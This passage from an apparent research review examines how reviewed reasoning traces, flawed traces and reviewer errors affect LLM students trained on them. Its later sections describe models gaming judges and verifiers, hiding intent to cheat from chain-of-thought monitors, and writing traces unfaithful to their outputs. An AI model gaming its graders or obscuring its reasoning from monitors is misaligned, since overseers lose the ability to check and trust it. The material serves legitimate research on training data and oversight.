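The uptake and handoff experiments, like GUARD, measure live performance, and none trained a student on the results. Among the experiments here, only Pyligent and the teacher comparison by Li and Goyal prepared training text. This difference matters most for failure rates, because a developer preparing training text can discard failed continuations and try again.

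If each valid warning led to a right answer 5.1% of the time, as in the pipeline, and repeated tries were independent, a developer would need about 20 continuations for each success. At the discussion's rate of 28.6%, it would take three or four. Low uptake would then mainly increase the compute needed. In practice the tries are not independent, and most of the successes would come from the easier problems, so the hardest ones would still be missing from the training set.

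An answer key also changes how readily a worker should accept criticism. In live use, a worker that follows every criticism will turn many right answers into wrong ones. When preparing training text, a developer can check the answer against the key before asking for a revision, and can reject a revision that makes a right answer wrong. A compliant worker is therefore safer in this setting, but the key does not protect against a false criticism of a sound step in a trace whose answer is already wrong.

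The cost results from the coding experiments carry over less well to training data. Restarting with Opus was cheaper than having it continue Haiku's work, and a developer who only wants correct solutions might also prefer to restart. But a strong model's fresh solution may be further from the student's own way of writing, and the experiments did not measure the effect of that difference.

An answer check also doesn't show whether the worker used the correction. If the worker ignores the comment on the divisor, starts the sales problem again and arrives at 15.75, the trace passes, even though it contains a criticism followed by reasoning unrelated to it. To exclude such traces, the developer would have to check that the first new step responds to the comment. Su and colleagues describe no such check in T3LLM.

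## What the student learns from reviewed reasoning

A trace can pass an answer check and still contain false steps, or criticism that the worker ignored. How hard a developer should work to remove these flaws depends on how much they harm the student, and the evidence conflicts. Some students learn well from traces that end in wrong answers, while others lose most of their accuracy when researchers plant errors in their training text.

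### Training on wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem. Where they could, they picked one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, and then fine-tuned small models on each set separately. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on the human-written solutions that come with most of the problems. Gemma-2-2B reached these scores:

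| Test | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | none exist | 16% | 36% |

Students trained on wrong-answer traces scored higher than those trained on correct human solutions on all three tests that have human solutions. The gap on GSM8K was even larger with Llama-3.1-8B, at 59% against 39%. However, the MATH difference for Gemma is only ten problems out of 500, and the scores are the best each student reached at any point in training, so chance may have affected the results.

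Training on traces with right answers more than doubled the student's score on Countdown, a task where it must combine given numbers to reach a target. A Countdown solution is one exact chain of operations, so a trace that is almost right is a poor example to learn from.

Chandra and colleagues think wrong-answer traces work because they are close to the student's own style and because many of their steps are sound. Six of the ten traces they read had only minor problems. To test closeness separately, they trained students on Gemma's paraphrases of the human solutions. Rewording the solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH from 17% to 20% and the larger Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, above the 34% the larger model reached with right-answer traces. But perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p per token, fell by only 3%. By that measure the paraphrases were barely closer to the student,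 so the new wording may have helped in some other way.

They also measured how much bad reasoning a student tolerates. Gemma-2-27B wrote wholly flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and the researchers mixed these with right-answer traces in different proportions. The last column gives the loss before training, which is lower for text closer to the student's own style:

| Training traces for Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy on MATH | Starting loss |
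|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Right-answer traces | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% wholly flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% wholly flawed | 8% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary wrong-answer traces | 19% | 0.58 |

Closeness can explain why a set with 25% nonsense does as well as correct human solutions, but not why the share of problems solved falls from 23% to 8%. The student starts with about the same loss on all the sets that Gemma wrote, so that fall comes from the false content. The untrained student solved 12% of the problems, so it learned nothing measurable when three quarters of the traces were flawed and got worse when all of them were flawed.

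Ordinary wrong-answer traces did about as much damage as replacing a quarter of the set with nonsense. Even the right-answer set contained errors, such as the double-counted course choices.

### Planted errors and reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, November 2026) reported much heavier losses from fine-tuning on errors, and a nearly complete recovery afterwards. The student was OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K.

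The researchers began with 601 wrong attempts by an early version of the model and sorted the mistakes into six types: a miscalculation, an invented number, a wrong operator, a right number in the wrong place, an extra step and a missing step. A program then inserted one type of mistake into correct solutions and recalculated everything after it. In one problem, for example, 12 brown-eyed students make up two thirds of a class, so the class has 12 × 3/2 = 18 students. To create a missing step, the program removes the division by 2, and the solution ends with 36.

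The error went into either the first or the last equation. Depending on the set, both the trace and the answer were wrong, only the trace was wrong, or only the answer was wrong. The share of corrupted traces ran from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Adding one set of correct traces gives 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 + 1 = 361 settings.

After fine-tuning on correct traces, the student solved 43.6% of problems at least once in two attempts. When every trace was corrupted, that score fell to an average of 13.8%, and almost to zero in the worst setting. Misra and colleagues then ran outcome-reward reinforcement learning on each student, and all of them ended near 60%. The worst finished only 1.8 points below the student that had started from correct traces. A student's score after fine-tuning did not predict its score after reinforcement learning.

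Yet reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning reached only 35.0%. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a solution, such as where the reasoning goes and how to present the answer. As evidence, they fine-tuned a model on eight three-line examples, each containing only a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then applied reinforcement learning. It reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when the fine-tuning used the full set of correct traces. Eight examples with correct sums gave 60.9%. False sums have no obvious advantage over true ones, so differences of this size may partly be chance.

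Misra and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to filter training traces as strictly if reinforcement learning follows. But they tested only one small model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and had a known answer for every training problem. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and these are common on GSM8K. In the InT experiments, which used much harder problems, the choice of starting text still made a large difference after the same reinforcement learning.

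The recovery is also a recovery of answers only. Misra and colleagues did not check whether the steps became sound again.

### Two filters with opposite results

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. They had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write traces for 1,000 hard problems, then cut each trace to the length that a sister model without long reasoning needed to solve the problem. If the sister model failed even with substantial hints, they kept the whole trace. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the resulting traces.

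Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025. Training on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues explain that the filter mostly removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems, and the spread in trace length shrank by more than three quarters.

These figures are weak evidence because the filtered set was less than half the size of the full one and each test has only 30 problems. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the unfiltered method scored 59.4% and 32.7% on the same two tests. So the unfiltered method's HMMT score differs by 20 points between two parts of the paper, which is as large as the filter's apparent effect.

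*EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed traces that reach the right answer by faulty steps. One example asks how many small antacids Jerry took along with two larger ones, given the total zinc. The trace counts the zinc in only one of the larger tablets, gets 3.67 small ones, and rounds down to 3 on the grounds that tablets are taken whole. Counting both larger tablets gives exactly 3.

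Their filter cuts a trace into five segments at points where DeepSeek-R1 is unsure of the next token. A small Qwen model then writes eight continuations from the end of each segment except the last. If the share of right answers ever falls from one segment to the next, the filter rejects the trace. This left 344,000 of the 395,000 traces in MetaMathQA, a public collection, and 480,000 of the 859,000 in another called NuminaMath. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests:

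| Student and collection | All traces | Filter with random cuts | Filter with cuts at uncertain points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 25.9% | 24.6% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 32.5% | 33.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 25.2% | 25.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 40.9% | 40.7% | 46.1% |

The random cuts serve as a control, showing that shrinking the collection doesn't help by itself. But the result also looks fragile, because a version that cut near uncertain points without spreading the cuts out did no better on average than random cuts. Li and colleagues believe the weaker versions let faulty traces through, but they did not count how many faulty steps each version removed.

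Li and colleagues also misdiagnose one of their examples. A table marks the days on which each of three people can't attend a meeting, and the task is to find the best day. The trace counts the marks for each day and correctly picks the day with the fewest. This method is valid, but they call it a reversal of the question. The mistakes are in the counts, which are wrong for three of the five days.

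### Why the results differ

How far the errors spread explains part of the disagreement. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), cited by Chandra and colleagues, found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations in training text but suffer from even a few errors that corrupt every later step. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that adding noise to single steps barely lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Misra and colleagues used a program that carried each error through to the end, and an error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last. This is a reason for a reviewer to prioritize early errors.

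The variety of errors may also matter. In each of the 360 corrupted settings, every planted error was of the same type and in the same position. When all the traces omit the same step in the first equation, the student can learn to omit it as a rule. The natural mistakes in wrong-answer traces vary from problem to problem, so they give the student no single wrong rule to learn. Some evidence fits this idea, since invented numbers, which the program drew at random, did less harm than the other five types. But the miscalculations were also random in size, and they were not clearly less harmful than the other types.

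A worker's mistakes are often not random. If a weak worker repeats a mistake across many problems and the reviewer always misses it, the training set would resemble one of these settings more than an ordinary mix of wrong answers.

Filtering out errors also removes problems from the training set, and these tend to be hard ones. With 421 traces left, Fan and colleagues may have had too few difficult examples, whereas Li and colleagues still had hundreds of thousands after their filter. The same loss appears in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), where a demonstrator model gets hints when it is stuck on a proof and a student is trained on the resulting traces. Only 768 traces came from problems the demonstrator had solved unaided. A student trained on those wrote 29 attempts that scored 6 or more, and one trained on the hinted traces wrote 41, against a baseline of 20.

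Filtering still helped there when it targeted defects in the text. The hinted set had produced only 25 such attempts before the researchers removed 121 traces in which generation had gone wrong. Removing another 219 traces, in which the demonstrator made no progress despite receiving the strongest hints, mainly taught the student to finish its answers.

The remaining difference is later training, since Chandra, Fan and Li and their colleagues all tested students straight after fine-tuning, before anything had corrected what the student had copied. Reinforcement learning can correct some of it, and can even use errors as training material. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model continued solutions whose openings each contained one planted error, and earned a reward only if it still reached the right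 answer. It matched ordinary reinforcement learning on normal problems, at 41%. It also became better at recovering from misleading openings, which ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve (19%, compared with 20% before training). Training on openings with faulty reasoning helped more than training on openings with faulty arithmetic. So a kind of error that would do a lot of damage if the student copied it may be the most useful kind for teaching the student to recover.

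### Traces within the student's reach

When several correct versions of a trace exist, a developer can choose the one that suits the student best. Zhu and colleagues chose the correction whose opening the student found most probable. If c₁ … cₙ are the tokens in the first eight sentences after the cut, q is the problem and p the sound prefix, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | q, p, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁),

with P the student's own probability.

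Scoring only the start of the correction works better than scoring all of it. With Llama-3.1-8B, scoring the first eight sentences gave an average accuracy of 79.0%, compared with 77.3% for the whole correction. Later sentences follow from reasoning that is already right, so the student assigns them high probability in every version, and including them obscures the difference at the turning point. Scoring only two or four sentences gave about 77%, probably because that is too little text to tell the versions apart.

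The choice of correction matters only if the candidates are good. When the teacher used one general instruction for all mistakes, scoring the start of each correction instead of the whole added just 0.5 points.

Picking the most probable text can go too far, because a student learns little from what it would have written anyway. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) looks for tokens that have a low probability, and so are new to the student, but still rank high among its options. A token with a probability of only 4% might be the student's second choice if the probability is spread across many tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, instead estimate how fast the student's loss falls on each trace, and favour traces that it learns quickly while keeping the selection varied. In their tests, this beat other ways of selecting traces across several models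 and tasks.

None of these scores measures whether a correction is true, so they are useful only after correctness has been checked. Checking the final answer may not be enough, though. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, studied a common remedy for problems the teacher can't solve, which is to show it the answer and ask for a trace that gets there. Training a strong reasoning model on its own traces of this kind sharply lowered its accuracy, even though every trace ended in the correct answer. The effect appeared in eight models from four families. It may partly explain why full rewrites did worse than replacement steps in the InT experiments. T3LLM should be less prone to this problem because it hides the answer from the worker.

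A student can also learn to predict corrections without learning to make them. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* describes a pilot in which Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on corrections that a program had checked. During training, the models gave higher probability to corrections for problems they had not seen, but they did not reliably recover from more errors, and their general accuracy sometimes fell. The pilot had only 25 and 20 test questions, and the models already solved about nine in ten before this training, so there was little room to improve. Still, it shows why a falling training loss is poor evidence that a student has learned to correct itself.

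### Right answers with invalid traces

All these comparisons measure the student's answers, not whether its own reasoning traces are sound. For most problems, a program can't check that. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026) uses an artificial version of grade-school mathematics in which a program can check whether a trace is sound.

Each problem in the iGSM set defines quantities in terms of one another, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. In one problem, every manatee has 18 ilea and 21 salivary glands, and every salt marsh has 21 manatees. The number of organs per manatee is 21 + 18 = 39, which is 16 modulo 23, and the number per marsh is 21 × 16 = 336, which is 14 modulo 23. A program checks that each step uses the right quantities. If a trace adds the number of manatees, rather than the number of glands, to the number of ilea, it still gets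 21 + 18, but the program rejects the step because the two numbers are equal only by coincidence.

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on valid traces for problems that take up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, nearly every right answer came with a valid trace. On problems with 23 operations, 2,376 of 4,096 answers were right, but 750 of those (31.6%) had an invalid trace. Slightly more than half of the invalid traces had correct arithmetic and defined every symbol, so their errors showed only when compared with the problem. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in some step. Most of the other invalid traces did not follow the required format closely enough for the program to read them.

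The students had seen only valid traces, so no reviewer could have prevented this by removing errors from the training set. The problems were simply longer than the ones in training.

Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training traces on purpose. For one group of students, they scrambled the words in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest intact. For another, they paired each problem with a trace from a different problem. These are the shares of right answers by number of operations:

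| Training traces | Up to 15 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the figures near that level mean little.

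In the second row, the student learned to begin every solution with gibberish. None of its traces passed the check, because the program calls a trace invalid if any part fails, yet its answers were as good as those of the student trained on valid traces. The scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was readable, which makes the result less surprising. A trace can therefore help a student compute an answer without being a proper derivation of it.

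A student trained on traces from other problems answered 82% of the training-length problems correctly, but a student that wrote no trace did better. The first student's accuracy came from short problems that it could solve without written steps, and the traces it wrote did not help.

### Better answers and worse steps

Similar gaps appear in ordinary language. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions. They then had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge individual steps for factual errors, with the question and the correct answer in view:

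| | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, one attempt | 72.9% | 76.3% | not given |
| Right answer, most common of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.4% | not given |
| Steps with an error, judged by Kimi | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with an error, judged by a clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The clinician checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. Kimi's percentages are probably too high, since it found far more errors in the teacher's steps than the clinician did. But every judge that Jiang and colleagues tried found more errors after training than before. The result also held when the researchers rewrote the traces to remove differences in tone, and when they hid the correct answer from the judge.

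On the 784 questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of false steps in its reasoning still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Anyone who trained another model on this student's correct-answer traces would pass on many more errors than before.

The student improved mostly on questions it had already been close to answering correctly. Before training, the correct option was often its second most common answer, and training made it the most common. This change requires much less medical knowledge than explaining the answer correctly. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to imitate the style of expert explanations without learning the facts behind them.

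Larger students showed the same effect more weakly. With 14 billion parameters, the error rate rose from 31.5% to 37.9%. Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy and many more false steps, improved on both measures. Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to medicine and treat their tests in mathematics and general science as evidence of where the effect stops. A medical explanation can easily contain false steps and still reach the right multiple-choice answer, whereas a false step in a calculation usually changes the result.

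The last column is the most troubling for a developer who pays for review. The student's steps were far worse than the steps it learned from, so it can't have copied most of its errors from the teacher. Jiang and colleagues did not train a student on reviewed traces. Removing the teacher's few mistakes might help a little, but better training text alone may not produce a student that writes true steps.

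### Reading a student's trace as evidence

People read traces to find out how a model reached its answer, and some safety monitoring depends on this practice. Training can produce many of the features that make a trace look like real reasoning. Earlier work on iGSM, for example, had taken short traces as a sign of planning, because the models computed only the quantities they needed. Puduppully and colleagues found that 99.9% of traces with 15 operations had no unnecessary steps when the training traces had none. When the training traces computed every quantity in the problem, the figure was 40.2%.

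They also took problems from the usual set and changed only the question, so that it asked for a different quantity. Among correct answers to 20-operation problems, the share of traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. The extra steps mostly led towards the quantity the original question asked for. The students had learned how to work out what a question needs, but they had also partly learned which quantity such problems usually ask for.

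*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) shows how flawed training traces could cause a student to stop using its own steps. The researchers trained very small models on calculations modulo 97 with one written step, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. In some training examples, they replaced the 18 in the written step with a random number but kept the correct final answer. Traces with this kind of error pass a check of the final answer alone.

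After training, the researchers changed the number in the model's written step and checked whether its answer changed. When false steps were rare in the training set, the answer changed too, so the model was computing it from the written step. Once the frequency of false steps passed a threshold, the model still wrote the step but computed the answer directly from the question. This makes sense because a step that is often wrong is a poor guide to the answer. The threshold depended on how many errors the questions contained.

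This is a reason to review traces that already reach correct answers, even when their errors barely reduce the student's accuracy. If many of them contain false steps, the student may learn to write steps that have little connection to its answers, which would make its traces less useful for monitoring it. The experiment used three-layer models and a single step of reasoning, on problems easy enough to solve without writing anything down. Larger models may be unable to solve long problems that way, and nobody has measured a threshold for them.

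The same test works on any student whose trace a developer can edit. Changing a step and letting the student continue shows whether the answer depends on that step, which can't be learned from reading the trace. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the student ignored the step, since the student may have corrected the planted error.

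## How the reviewer's mistakes reach the final answers

A reviewer can miss an error, flag a sound step, cut a trace in the wrong place or write a wrong correction. Checking the final answer filters out some of these mistakes before training. In the sales problem, where the worker divides a four-month total of 57 by five, a mistake gets past this check.

### Four mistakes in one small trace

If the reviewer misses the bad division, the trace ends in 18.6 instead of 15.75, and an answer check removes it. The check can't remove a trace that reaches the right answer despite an error, such as the one that double-counts the course choices.

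Now suppose the worker had correctly divided by four, but the reviewer wrongly objected to leaving the peak month out of the total of 57. If the worker accepts the objection, it adds the peak, divides 87 by five and answers 30 − 17.4 = 12.6. The answer check removes that trace, so the student learns nothing false, but the developer loses a good example. If the worker ignores the objection, it reaches 15.75 again, and the trace passes the check with the false criticism still in it.

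A developer who discards flagged traces keeps such criticism out but loses more good examples, mostly on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, cites a reviewer that rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

A reviewer can cut a trace too early or too late. If it cuts the original trace at step 2, the worker loses a correct sum and has to compute it again. The answer will often still be right, so the trace passes with a comment that criticises a correct step. Cutting at step 4 does more harm, because it leaves the false mean of 11.4 in the prefix. If the worker then subtracts the correct mean, 14.25, the trace still passes an answer check. If the developer trains on both the prefix and the correction, as in InT, the student also learns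 the bad division as if it were correct.

A wrong correction usually leads to a wrong answer. If the reviewer had written "57 / 3 = 19", the worker would have answered 11, and the check would have removed the trace. But a false remark can survive if the result doesn't depend on it, as happened with the muddled remark about the Fibonacci word. A false step can also survive if the worker later undoes it. In InT, such a step could enter the training set without the worker's recovery, because InT selects corrections by their continuations but leaves the continuations out of the training text.

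### How many flawed traces get through

Let p be the share of traces that are flawed, s the share of flawed traces that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound traces that it wrongly flags. The reviewer passes p(1−s) of all traces by mistake and (1−p)(1−f) correctly, so the share of flawed traces among those it passes is

p(1−s) / [p(1−s) + (1−p)(1−f)].

Take 1,000 traces with p = 0.3, s = 0.8 and f = 0.1. Of the 300 flawed traces, the reviewer catches 240 and misses 60. Of the 700 sound ones, it flags 70 and passes 630. The training set therefore has 690 traces, of which 60, or 8.7%, are flawed. The table changes one number at a time:

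| Case | Flawed among passed | Sound among flagged |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, s = 0.8, f = 0.1 | 8.7% | 23% |
| Reviewer misses half as many errors (s = 0.9) | 4.5% | 21% |
| Reviewer raises half as many false alarms (f = 0.05) | 8.3% | 13% |
| Weaker worker (p = 0.6) | 25% | 8% |
| Stronger worker (p = 0.05) | 1.2% | 70% |

Reducing false alarms barely makes the training set cleaner, but it means fewer good traces are sent for correction. The last row matters for developers working with strong models, because when few traces contain errors, even a decent reviewer mostly sends sound traces for correction.

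If the developer also discards wrong answers, p and s should describe only the traces with right answers. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 16% of such traces in their physics sample. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 as before, about 4% of the passed traces would be flawed. But a reviewer may find it harder to spot an error that leaves the answer right, and if it caught only 40% of the flawed traces, 11% of those passed would be flawed.

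The rate f applies to a whole trace. If a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, it passes all 50 steps of a sound trace with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so it flags about 39% of such traces.

These numbers are illustrative, and measured rates vary widely between reviewers and problem sets. The 39% also assumes that false alarms occur independently across steps. If the reviewer instead tends to wrongly flag a particular method, its false alarms will be concentrated in the traces that use that method. It then flags fewer traces overall, but the method may disappear from the training set.

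### Errors that worker and reviewer share

The formula holds only if s describes how well this reviewer checks this worker's traces. A developer who measures s on another model's traces may greatly overestimate it, since similar models tend to make, and accept, the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 300 flawed traces rest on a misconception that the reviewer shares. The reviewer misses all 100 and, at its usual rate, 40 of the other 200. The training set then has 140 flawed traces out of 770, or 18%, about twice the original estimate.

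Adding a second reviewer helps much less than it would if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. Two independent reviewers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%, or 12 of the 300 flawed traces. If both share the worker's misconception, at least 100 still get through. In tests on programming problems, Zhou found that 16.4% of the wrong programs got past all three reviewers, 2.4 times the rate expected if the reviewers erred independently. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

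### False alarms about one kind of question

False alarms can also have effects beyond wasting good traces. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the reviewer accepted it and 0 if the reviewer rejected it, while "I don't know" earned half a point. One reviewer was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, set to accept only the 35% of answers it rated most likely to be right.

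Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of them correctly, and the reviewer rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it could name before, although none of the 187 had appeared in training. It hadn't forgotten them, since it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

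To confirm the cause, they copied a somewhat more lenient reviewer's verdicts and changed only the twelve. With all twelve accepted, Llama refused to name 5% of the capitals, and with all twelve rejected, 90%. A majority vote of five reviewers didn't help, because all five shared the doubt. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals were about the same as when an equally strict reviewer rejected at random, so a developer watching only those numbers would not have noticed the loss.

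Missed errors spread much less. When the reviewer accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that one question, and about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A false method in a reasoning trace could spread further, because a student can apply it to other problems in a way it can't apply an isolated fact. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a reviewer of reasoning steps, so it is only a guess that frequent false alarms on, say, proofs by cases would teach a student to avoid such proofs.

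### Training against the reviewer's verdict

Correcting traces once does not train the worker to satisfy the reviewer. But when the worker is also the student and the process repeats, training it on the traces that the reviewer passes makes everything the reviewer passes more common, including the errors it misses. Using the verdict as a reward has the same effect more directly. The catch rate s then falls as training shifts the worker's errors toward those the reviewer misses.

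In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write four answers to each GSM8K training problem and judge them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. Over two rounds, the share of test answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%, measured against an answer key not used in training. By the end, more than three quarters of the accepted answers were wrong.

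The share of answers a reviewer accepts is p(1−s) + (1−p)(1−f), the denominator of the earlier formula, with p now the share of wrong answers. This share minus the share of right answers, 1 − p, is p(1−s) − (1−p)f, which can't exceed p. So a worker that is usually wrong leaves the most room for this failure. Zhou created that condition on purpose by suppressing the model's usual reasoning. When the model reasoned at length and was right 84% of the time, the gap between the two shares was 9 points instead of 74. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the worker mostly fails, which are also where developers most need new training traces.

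The reward was the cause, since accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap stayed flat when Zhou instead rewarded matches with the known answer. The newly accepted errors were cleanly written and shorter on average than the earlier ones, but had wrong arithmetic, so layout tricks don't explain why they were accepted. Results varied more with Google's Gemma-3-12B, where acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

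Even without training, selecting outputs by a reviewer's verdicts can widen the gap between the share the reviewer accepts and the share that is correct. On programming problems, a small Qwen model judged its own programs. With a single program, the share it accepted exceeded the share that passed the tests by 20 points. When it chose among 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The same could happen in any pipeline that uses a reviewer to keep the best of several traces.

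*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes another case, which arose by accident. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on factual questions, as judged by GPT-4o, jumped from about 5% to 95% during training, but only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to write in a style with headings, bullet points and bold text that GPT-4o accepted. Other models in the same series of experiments behaved normally.

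Random errors in the reward are much less dangerous than consistent ones because the model can't learn to exploit them. In a study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a Qwen model trained with the reward reversed on 40% of its questions still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", which a model can learn to produce, and the model ended at 0.6% on arithmetic tasks instead of 85.6%. Models can also exploit step scorers. When one served as the reward in reinforcement learning, 43% of the model's gain disappeared after the researchers rephrased its responses, so much of the gain had come from wording.

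Flawed training text can make later gaming worse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of the fine-tuning traces gamed a test. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six models trained on these traces began to game the test too, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without these traces also learned to game the test, but their performance only levelled off. Reinforcement learning did correct the answers of Misra and colleagues' student models, but it rewarded them for matching a correct answer key. If the reward had counted a copied error as correct, the models would have had no incentive to drop it.

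### Rewarding what the trace contains

Training a worker on a reviewer's scores for its reasoning steps may change what it writes without changing what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalising a model for traces that reveal an intention to cheat can teach it to leave the intention out and keep cheating. The resulting traces would look better to a reviewer but be less useful to anyone monitoring the model.

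OpenAI adopted a policy against grading chain-of-thought (CoT) traces during reinforcement learning (RL), but later discovered that it had accidentally graded them while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reported no clear loss in how well the traces revealed misbehaviour, though its tests could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI kept the policy because it still expects enough grading pressure to do damage.

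Anthropic has repeatedly trained against its models' chain of thought by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research points out that if a developer starts a new model on an affected model's reasoning traces, the new model could partly inherit the misleading reasoning. The same risk applies to any student model that learns from another model's traces.

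A trace can mislead a reviewer even when it isn't part of the reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded only the output, but for the wrong thing. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured exceeding it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their traces mainly discussed how to stay within it. Across three tasks and three models, a monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the attempts that gamed the reward. A reviewer looking for the first wrong step would have found little wrong in such a trace, because the fault is that the output doesn't match the reasoning.

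Later results suggest that developers can undo some of this damage. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from training records what the reward actually favoured, then put that description into the prompt. Models trained with this prompt mentioned the real goal in their traces, which raised the two measures of monitorability by 24 and 42 points on average. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that strengthens the statistical link between trace and output. This stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with deliberately degraded traces.

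### Checking against a reference answer

A reference answer is the most reliable defence against accepting wrong answers. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) gave several judges the reference answer and compared their verdicts with human labels on 100 responses from before training and 100 from after. None of the judges accepted a response that people had labelled wrong; their only mistakes were rejecting correct ones. Programs that compare answers by fixed rules also mainly err by rejecting correct answers. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and had often been rejected because they used a different notation.

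But checking the final answer against a reference doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* tested models on finding a general rule from labelled examples. When the verifier checked only the labels, training taught models to take shortcuts that produced the right labels without a general rule. A stricter verifier that also posed the task in a logically equivalent form eliminated the shortcuts. A developer could test a trace's method in a similar way by changing the problem. For instance, adding Music to the list of courses would make the double count produce a wrong answer, which even a simple answer check would catch.

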